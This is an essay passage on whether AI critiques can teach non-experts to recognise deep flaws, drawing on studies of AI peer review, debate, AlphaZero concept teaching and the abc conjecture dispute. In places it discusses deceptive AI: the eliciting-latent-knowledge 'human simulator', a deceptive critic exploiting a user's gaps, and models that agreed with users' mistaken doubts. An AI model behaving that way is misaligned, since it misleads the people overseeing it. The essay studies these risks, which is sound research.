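Experts do much better with AI critiques. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The reviews came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code as well as the text. The scientists took 469 hours to assess 2,960 separate criticisms, deciding whether each was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and had enough evidence.

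They judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The correct AI criticisms tended to be more important than the human ones. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% met all three criteria, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of those were correct. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the scientist seldom did because it took so long.

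An evaluator without this expertise could catch some of the AI's incorrect criticisms but not others. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. The expert replied that the correction was in lines 489 to 496, where a lay evaluator with some patience could also have found it. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert called it irrelevant because teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such details internal. An outsider could not have learned this from the paper or the critique. Experts commenting on the AI reviews cited unfamiliarity with a field's customs more often than any other weakness, so many of the AI's poorest criticisms would look sound to someone from outside the field.

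Experts were less reliable at spotting bad criticisms than the headline figures suggest. On 27 of the papers, a second expert judged the same criticisms, human and AI, and the two agreed about correctness 86% of the time. But experts accepted most criticisms, and two people who accepted that many at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which works better for such lopsided judgments and came out at 0.82. If the two experts rejected criticisms at similar rates, it follows that when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only a little over a third of the time.

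### AI-flagged errors in mathematics

Mathematics offers clearer cases, because experts can usually settle whether a proof contains an error. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. This is a small sample. A checker whose flags were right only 60% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 13 attempts. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

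One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. The AI reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly but that the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples showing that a published theorem was false as stated. Castillo-Ramirez considers speed the great advantage. A mathematician who is told that a lemma fails for n = 2, and sees why, can verify the failure in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

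Larger checks have produced similar results. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of the 316 problems (83%) that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers on AI. One proof treated G(a + b) as equal to G(a) + G(b), but in general the left side is only known to be no larger than the right, just as one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. Someone who has studied the subject sees the mistake as soon as they read the critique, while someone who hasn't finds both versions of the line equally plausible. The proof is easy to repair.

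Some of the errors were more serious. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI proof checker called OSVerify, which found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers that OpenAI had released on major open problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found a major error in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer had presented in 2022. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that broke the proof again.

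AI has also helped authors find errors in established work. *Representations of p-adic reductive groups* (2026), a revised textbook, reports that proofreading with Claude turned up mathematical errors as well as typing mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes translating theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal into a form that a computer can check, then asking AI models to look for problems and reviewing the findings by hand. In seven of the papers, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

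AI checks can also approve a faulty proof. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked three models to check a published proof with a known gap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the gap at once. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.8 called the proof correct and acknowledged the problem only after the economist raised doubts about continuity. Those two models would have falsely reassured an evaluator who knew too little to raise those doubts. Such an evaluator could not safely rely on pressing the model either, since Bowman and colleagues found that their assistant too readily agreed with users' misunderstandings.

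A reported error can be a false alarm for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an apparent error that reviewers withdrew once they saw the original typeset file. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF.

The people who confirmed these flaws were the papers' authors, specialists in the same area, or researchers who had just spent time translating the theorems. The errors were hard to find, and some had survived years in print or a dozen rounds of checking. But they were shallow for the people who judged them, as immortal time bias is for an epidemiologist. The critics pointed out the errors and sometimes supplied evidence, but did not need to teach these people how to understand them.

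### Non-experts and deep flaws

Researchers have hardly studied whether a critique can teach a non-expert to confirm a deep flaw, partly because they tend to exclude such flaws from their experiments. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos and then showed them an AI's scores and reasons, some of which the researchers had replaced with errors. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the AI's correct judgments, so their agreement was some evidence that the AI was right. But the researchers had excluded any error that a rater would need outside knowledge to identify, so that raters could check every error against the video.

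A deep flaw still turned up in a video on cell division, which said that DNA is copied in prophase I, an early stage of the division. The cell actually copies its DNA before division begins. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation when they first watched the video, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. This would have been a good chance to test whether a short biology lesson would let the raters confirm the flaw, and whether they would reject an equally fluent lesson about a nonexistent mistake.

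Evidence on whether judges check a critic's claims or defer to them is more direct when the judge is itself an AI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with and without a critic. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, judges checked the answer far less often when given a critique, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. People may not behave like these models, but the study shows that adding a critic can make a judge check less.

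The closest anyone has come to testing teaching on people is an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across all conditions, 507 people without relevant expertise judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, which was true in some sessions and false in others. Accuracy was 51% before the advice and 49% after it. If the split was even, people accepted false statements about as often as true ones, so their agreement was no evidence that a statement was true. This happened even though the adviser had not been trained to make wrong answers convincing.

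People did better when they read a debate between two AI models, each defending a different statement. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, although guessing would have scored 50%. An opponent who points out weaknesses in an argument supplies some of the information that the lone adviser left out. But people can improve on the debated statements without learning about the subject, either because a debater pointed out a flaw or because they trusted whichever side argued better. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave some people a related question that the debate had not covered. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. The later question asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that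 supersonic airliners had flown could work out the answer.

People got 58% of these related questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues note that people scored almost the same on the statements under debate, and take this as a sign that the benefit carried over. But given the uncertainty, the true scores could differ by more than ten points in either direction. Even a clear result would have shown only that people had learned a fact, not a way of reasoning like the one needed for the Oscar flaw.

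## Whether people can learn what only the machine knows

An AI critic can teach an evaluator to see a deep flaw only if people can learn the knowledge that reveals it. The first premise of the argument for teaching is that they can. This is hardly in doubt when the critic's knowledge comes from textbooks, because people wrote them. But models also learn things that nobody has written down, and some flaws may be visible only to a critic that has learned them.

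### How teaching could fail

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, argues in detail that such knowledge might not reach people in time. Its example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security camera will show if the vault's machinery carries out a given sequence of actions. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end. But some sequences let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it. People watching the predicted video see nothing wrong, even though the model can predict it only if its calculations somehow represent the tampering.

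One possible remedy is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, but two very different ways of answering would fit all of those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the model's own calculations imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Training on these cases cannot distinguish the two, and the human simulator gives wrong answers in the cases where people need help.

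One way to separate them is to teach the people who supply the answers, so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues test this idea with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. For simplicity, they treat the model's understanding and people's understanding each as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables such as "the camera works" and "the video shows a diamond". Arrows run to each variable from the ones it depends on, and each dependence has probabilities. In this picture, learning something means adding or changing variables and arrows.

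The builder proposes that AI assistants help people improve their understanding. People already do this by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Assistants could speed it up enormously and explain the results, until people could recognise kinds of tampering they would never have thought of. The breaker grants, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and as helpful as their abilities allow.

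The breaker replies that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas scientists make only changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Training a more powerful successor could take far fewer resources than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Similarly, the vault's model might exploit a fact about computer hardware that the assistants, with similar resources, never manage to teach anyone.

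The builder answers that if gradient descent finds better models of the world, people could adopt the best one. A computer would search through possible changes to people's Bayes net, estimate how well people would predict the videos after each change, and pick the change that helped most. Researchers call this approach imitative generalization.

The breaker's last move is ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. The Bayes net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds, robbers or anything else people care about. Someone who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. In a simple case, the model would track only atoms, and somebody would have to work out which patterns of atoms are diamonds. Christiano and colleagues think such a tidy mismatch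 is unlikely. They worry more about a messy one, in which the model's categories have no short explanation and people would not even recognise them as abstractions.

Even then, people might still be able to learn what the model knows, because understanding a model they already have could be much easier than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being handed the code for our universe by aliens who are simulating it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules from inside. With the code and its output side by side, understanding might "click into place", perhaps within "a mere few years", because the correct match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues are still not satisfied, because they want to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any model.

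They deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation, however improbable, in which it fails. They do this because they fear that methods suited to human-level AI will stop working soon after AI passes that level. They also want a method that needs only slightly more computing than training the model without it. The objection about gradient descent depends on this limit, since people doing science with an unlimited budget might learn whatever gradient descent learns. They concede that somebody might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, and they find it plausible that models think mostly in human concepts. Their argument therefore shows that teaching could fail, but not that it usually does.

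A critic also has an easier task than the assistants in the vault, because it only has to explain the flaw, not everything it has learned or even how it found the flaw. Suppose a critic picked out the Oscar study because of thousands of faint patterns in the wording of medical papers. Nobody could learn those patterns, but the comparison with birthday parties would still show what is wrong with the study. The premise is doubtful only when a flaw has no such independent explanation. For example, a critic might warn that a newly designed protein would fold into the wrong shape, based only on a network's prediction. An evaluator could have a laboratory make the protein and check its shape, but might have no way to learn beforehand why the warning was right.

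### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge that only a machine has, because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. This counts against a complete ontology mismatch, at least in a game whose rules and aim the program shares with people.

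Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what people did not already have and tried to teach it to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights, v, whose weighted sum with the activations is higher when the concept is more strongly present. To find concepts that explain plans, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered in its search. Writing z⁺ for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse one, they looked for the v with the smallest total weights that satisfied, at every step t of the line,

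v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. To find concepts that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar, or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach them to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped much less. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they then kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than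 from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The rejected concepts were not necessarily unteachable, since many may have been familiar or useless.

The students were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's chosen lines of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts at any stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

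| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Solved before studying the lines | Solved afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move for White, bringing a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The detour takes an extra move, but the pushed pawn leaves Black's king less well protected. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not been pushed. After seeing the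 line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why. The grandmaster's score on puzzles based on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure. One concept involved using extra space on the board and not hurrying to win back a lost pawn. Before any teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept. After the teaching, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in another such puzzle because Black had a reply that kept the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, that reply left a black rook badly placed. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then played something else. The researchers suspect that players followed familiar principles even when they had learned the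 new idea.

With only four players and no control group, the study can't establish how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves. They could have tested this by comparing concept positions with random ones, as they had when teaching the network, but they did not do so with people. The players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, but this figure is less certain than the reported standard error of 0.12 suggests, because the published counts imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The study is best read as a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues suggest, which makes it plausible that some people can learn some of the knowledge a machine has found.

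The grandmasters were already at the frontier of human chess, whereas an evaluator facing a deep flaw starts out lacking knowledge. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so the researchers didn't have to put the concepts into words. The researchers found even a rough description hard to write, and said it was not clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. And because AlphaZero's lines counted as the correct answers, the players never had to reject a bad lesson. In principle they could have, since a chess player can check a doubtful plan with another strong program or play it out and see who wins, but nobody can settle a dispute about the lifespans of actors that way.

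### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers many more people. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and superhuman programs became available to other players soon afterwards. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of these programs, KataGo, to score more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its chance of winning falls short of that of the program's best move. If the best move offers a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97.

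Move quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also examined the novel move in each game, meaning the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points on average, and other moves by 0.6. Novel moves had been clearly worse than other moves before 2016, but the difference almost disappeared afterwards.

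Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues therefore removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves made just after an opponent departed from the program's recommended play had improved as well. Players seem to have learned something general that they could use in unfamiliar positions.

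A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a natural experiment supports the link to AI. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

However, people have not learned everything the programs could teach. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength and notes that no human has passed 3,900. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 1,600. Some of this gap may come from the number of positions a computer can examine, which no person could learn to match. Professionals also had years to learn from the programs and could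 check any move they wondered about, advantages that an evaluator judging a critique does not have.

### A machine's strategy that people passed on

A randomised experiment by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had the control group that the chess study lacked. In it, 1,155 people collected points by making ten moves through a network of linked nodes. Most people took the best reward available at each step, which earned up to 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early on, which opened up links worth 400 points each and earned up to 2,650 in total. People rarely found these larger rewards because they avoided the losses. A simple learning program found them in about five minutes of training by playing through the networks thousands of times.

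The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, the program filled three of the eight places in the first generation. From the second generation on, each player chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, saw that player's moves and then tried new networks. In the 15 groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people in the last generation still used the strategy, having learned it only from other people. The other six groups learned it and later lost it. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the mixed groups also described in writing the idea of accepting losses, although nobody had explained it to them.

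So people can learn a strategy that they would almost never have found themselves, apply it to new cases and put it into words. But this strategy fits into a sentence, and the researchers chose the task carefully after pilot experiments in which people discovered simpler strategies without help and could not learn ones that required long, precise sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues say that people have not been able to learn from AlphaFold in this way. It predicts proteins' shapes better than people can, but has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of case in mind, although it shows only that nobody has learned the knowledge so far.

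Participants could also use scores to choose whom to learn from. About 87% picked the highest scorer available, which in the second generation was usually a machine. In the researchers' computer simulations, good strategies spread poorly when learners could not tell who was doing well. Someone judging a claim about an unfamiliar flaw usually has no such score.

### When the explanation comes from a model

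The grandmasters and the network players learned from demonstrations. An explanatory critique relies mainly on words. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a suitable test in 1988, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends for AI systems that make scientific discoveries. In Michie's terms, a weak machine learner improves its own predictions, while an ultra-strong one also communicates what it has learned in a way that improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the same data alone. Researchers measure the effect as

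average score with the machine's explanations − average score from studying the examples alone

A machine's explanations can make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a strategy that a program had worked out for a simple two-player game. Explanations within what the researchers call a cognitive window helped people do better than those who had taught themselves, but explanations outside it left people doing significantly worse than if they had received none.

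Those explanations followed templates that experts had written by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write them instead. The explanations taught a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which was to choose the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, whatever its result. Participants learned the strategy on circuits, then tried to use it to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list. Those who received the models' explanations did no better than those who taught themselves. Short explanations by experts helped only the learners who started at a higher level.

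The experts' explanations showed that this strategy can be put in a form people can learn. The models failed to find that form, and models acting as judges missed the failure, preferring the machine-written explanations. A critic could fall short in the same way even if Christiano and colleagues' worst case never arises. The trial was exploratory and used language models from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would explain the same strategy. Its more lasting lesson is that developers should test explanations on people rather than on other models.

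### Models that keep track of what a person knows

Every learner in these experiments saw a fixed lesson or a recording. A conversational model could adapt its lesson to the person. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes building models that do this deliberately. Interpretability is research into how models arrive at their outputs, usually by examining their internal workings. In agentic interpretability, the model helps the user gradually understand it better over a long conversation. It infers what the user knows and where they are confused, offers explanations they did not ask for, and changes its approach when an explanation fails.

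Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, design puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability, and answer questions about why a tempting move fails. Models could also introduce words for concepts that have no name in human language. Being able to ask questions would address a weakness of the grandmaster study, where the players could not ask AlphaZero how it would respond to their own ideas. But the examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment in which such a conversation taught anyone something new.

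Testing the proposal would be difficult. Two users with the same training may want different explanations, and a small change in wording can change the conversation. Because the user's replies shape the lesson, researchers can't easily repeat it or compare it with another. When the knowledge is superhuman, they may also have no way to check whether the user has learned something true.

Kim and colleagues' more serious caveat is that their approach relies on the model's cooperation, so a conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead the user. For high-stakes safety work with possibly deceptive models, they think examining the model's internals directly is a better fit. They suggest combining the two methods by altering parts of a model while it explains itself and checking whether its explanations match the effects. Without a check like this, knowing what a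 user doesn't know would help a deceptive critic as much as an honest one, because the deceptive critic could choose false steps that the user could not catch.

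## Inferential distance, and telling a flaw from a gap in the reader

The second premise of the argument for teaching is that explanation can cover the distance from what the evaluator already knows to what reveals the flaw. Even if people can learn what reveals a flaw, that distance may be long. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argues that explainers routinely underestimate it, going back one step in their reasoning when they need to go back two or more. He argues that a clear argument has to start from what the audience knows or accepts and lay out a path from there.

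### Counting the steps

Yudkowsky writes only of steps and paths, but a diagram makes it possible to count them. Write down every idea the evaluator needs in order to recognise the flaw, and draw an arrow to each idea from the ones it builds on. Then cross out everything the evaluator already knows. The inferential distance is the number of ideas in the longest chain that remains. Writing d(x) for the distance to an idea x,

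d(x) = 0 if the evaluator already knows x

d(x) = 1 + the largest d(p) among the ideas p that x builds on, if not

An unfamiliar idea that builds on nothing else has a distance of 1. A flaw is as distant as the most distant idea it requires, so a shallow flaw has a distance of 0.

This distance differs from the total number of things to learn. A contract might use 30 terms that are new to the reader, but if the drafter defines each one in everyday words, the distance is only 1. The reader can look up the terms in any order or divide them among colleagues. A proof might use six unfamiliar ideas, each defined in terms of the one before, which puts the last at a distance of 6. Readers have to learn these ideas in order, because they can't understand the sixth without the fifth, and misunderstanding the first can make them misunderstand all the others.

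For a lay reader of the Oscar debate, the diagram has five ideas.

| Idea | Builds on | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A. An actor who wins late in life must have lived long enough to win | Nothing new | 1 |
| B. Counting actors as winners only from the day they win removes those guaranteed years | A | 2 |
| C. Good health can make winning and long life go together, even if neither causes the other | Nothing new | 1 |
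| D. Counting from the win can still favour winners, because actors who stay healthy get more chances to win | B and C | 3 |
| E. Adjusting for past nominations may not remove this bias, because a win can change later nominations | D | 4 |

The flaw in the 2001 study requires only idea A, so a paragraph about birthday parties can teach it. The flaw in the 2006 reanalysis requires four ideas and has a distance of 3. A reader who already knows idea C, perhaps from an article about coffee drinkers who also smoke, has three ideas left to learn instead of four. The distance is still 3, because the longest chain runs through A and B. For an epidemiologist, who knows all five ideas, the distance is zero.

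These counts depend on how finely someone divides the ideas. A patient teacher might split idea A into three. The counts are useful for comparing flaws when the same person has divided the ideas in the same way, and they show where a lesson has to begin.

### Why explainers misjudge the distance

In Yudkowsky's example of a failed explanation, a biologist defends evolution by saying it is the simplest explanation. This argument persuades a physicist, because both have absorbed a long history of science in which simple theories won. Someone without that background finds the remark interesting but not convincing. The biologist comes across as arrogant and thinks the listener is stupid.

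Yudkowsky traces the mistake to human prehistory. In bands of at most 200 people without writing, everyone shared the same background knowledge, so someone who found an oasis only had to explain where it was. The essay contains no data for this story, but experts could misjudge beginners even if it is false.

Experiments suggest that experts have trouble judging what beginners need. The psychologist Pamela Hinds reported in 1999 that people with more expertise in a task were worse at predicting how long beginners would take to do it. They underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct this did not help much. In later work, Hinds and colleagues found that experts also gave beginners more abstract instructions than people who had only just learned the task. An expert may therefore leave out steps and describe the rest in terms the beginner cannot yet use.

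An AI critic can find out what the evaluator knows by asking questions. Before explaining the flaw in the 2006 reanalysis, it could describe a study in which coffee drinkers die younger, mention that many of them smoke, and ask what the study shows about coffee. A wrong answer would suggest that the evaluator lacks idea C. The critic could start with the most advanced idea and work backwards along each chain until it reached an idea the evaluator could already use.

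This should help with gaps the critic has anticipated. But the critic can ask only about ideas in its diagram, and it may have left out one that seemed too obvious to mention. Good questions are also hard to write, as GPT-4's poor guidance in Recchia and colleagues' experiment suggests, though current models may do better.

A more serious problem arises when the critic is wrong. If an evaluator rejects a false claim, a critic that treats the claim as true will look for an idea the evaluator is missing. It will probably find one, because every lay evaluator has gaps in their knowledge. "I don't see why that follows" is the right response to a bad argument, but evaluators will naturally say it about a good argument too if it relies on ideas they haven't learned.

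### When confusion is evidence

How much a reader's confusion reveals depends on how often that reader gets stuck on sound arguments. Let g be the probability, before anyone reads a particular step, that the step is faulty. Let s be the probability that this reader would get stuck on it if it were sound. If the reader would certainly get stuck on a faulty step, then

P(step is faulty | reader is stuck) = g / (g + (1 − g)s)

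Suppose one step in ten is faulty and readers always get stuck on faulty steps. When a specialist who gets stuck on only 5% of sound steps gets stuck on a step, the probability that it is faulty is about 69%. For an outsider who gets stuck on 80% of sound steps, it is about 12%, barely above the initial 10%. The calculation is easy for readers who know how often they get stuck on sound steps, but a reader who lacks the background usually can't tell how much of it is missing.

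Mathematicians have faced this difficulty for more than a decade in a dispute over a proof of the abc conjecture. The dispute is a hard case for explanatory critiques because the critics and defenders are all professionals who have had years to explain themselves.

### Mochizuki's proof

The abc conjecture, which dates from 1985, concerns positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime once, and call the result d. Usually d is much larger than c. For 10 + 21 = 31, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 31, so d is 6,510. But 3 + 125 = 128 involves only 2, 3 and 5, so d is just 30. The conjecture is that triples like the second are rare in a precise sense. For every ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples satisfy

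c > d^(1 + ε)

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof based on a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The four main papers, about 720 pages in total, appeared in 2021 in the journal of Mochizuki's own institute. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) points out that the papers passed peer review and writes that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times".

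Most number theorists could not follow the proof. According to Fesenko, a mathematician who defends the theory, readers first need to study étale fundamental groups and then several developments in anabelian geometry, which tries to recover geometric objects from groups of symmetries attached to them. Fesenko writes that nobody can digest these prerequisites in a relatively short time, but that some PhD students who began with almost no arithmetic geometry succeeded during their doctorates. If so, explanation can give readers the background they lack, but it takes years.

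The two sides also disagree about who should close the inferential distance. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued three months after the announcement that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Mochizuki responds to such complaints by saying that researchers normally write for a small circle of experts, because a paper cannot also provide a whole graduate education. Both positions are reasonable, but neither helps a stuck reader decide whether the proof is wrong.

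### The missing j²

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in related areas of mathematics, went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Mochizuki's *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15 – 20, 2018* (2019) gives a schedule that adds up to between 23 and 30 hours of talks over five days. Scholze and Stix then reported in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that there was no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes Stix calling the problem a "serious, unfixable gap".

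Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The proof turns the conjecture into a question about elliptic curves, a type of curve that number theorists use to study equations in whole numbers. For each curve, let Q be a positive number that measures its size in a certain sense, and let D be another quantity, never negative, that should limit how large Q can be. Let n be a whole number chosen to suit the curve. Leaving out error terms, Mochizuki's inequality, as Scholze and Stix present it, is

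−Q ≤ the average of (jD − j²Q) over j = 1, 2, …, n

When n = 3, the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2 and the average of their squares is 14/3, so the inequality becomes −Q ≤ 2D − (14/3)Q. This rearranges to Q ≤ (6/11)D, which is the kind of limit the proof needs. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning actually gives the inequality without the factor j². It then becomes −Q ≤ 2D − Q, which reduces to 0 ≤ 2D. That is true of every curve and places no limit on Q.

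Scholze and Stix trace the lost factor to the way the proof compares measurements. The proof uses two copies of the same mathematical setting and links an object in one to an object in the other, even though ordinary measurement makes one of them j² times as large. Getting an inequality requires converting all the measurements to one scale. In Kyoto, Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the copies of the real numbers involved and the conversions between them. With the natural conversions, the diagram is consistent but j² disappears. If Mochizuki puts j² into one of the conversions, the diagram becomes inconsistent, because a number that goes all the way round it comes back j² times as large, as if changing money through several currencies and back produced four times the original sum.

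A lay reader who can rearrange an inequality can confirm part of this critique, that the result is worthless without the factor j². But to confirm that the factor disappears, the reader has to know whether the natural conversions are the right ones, which depends on the theory.

During the week in Kyoto, the participants narrowed a huge disagreement to one step, as a debate between AI models is supposed to do. In principle, a judge can then ignore everything that step does not depend on, and a debater can expose a bad step without teaching the judge a correct replacement. This leaves the judge with less to learn, but it may not reduce the inferential distance, because the disputed step may be the one with the longest chain of prerequisites. The judge may then prefer a false answer that fits what they already know to a true one that requires an unfamiliar concept.

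### Whether the simplification is allowed

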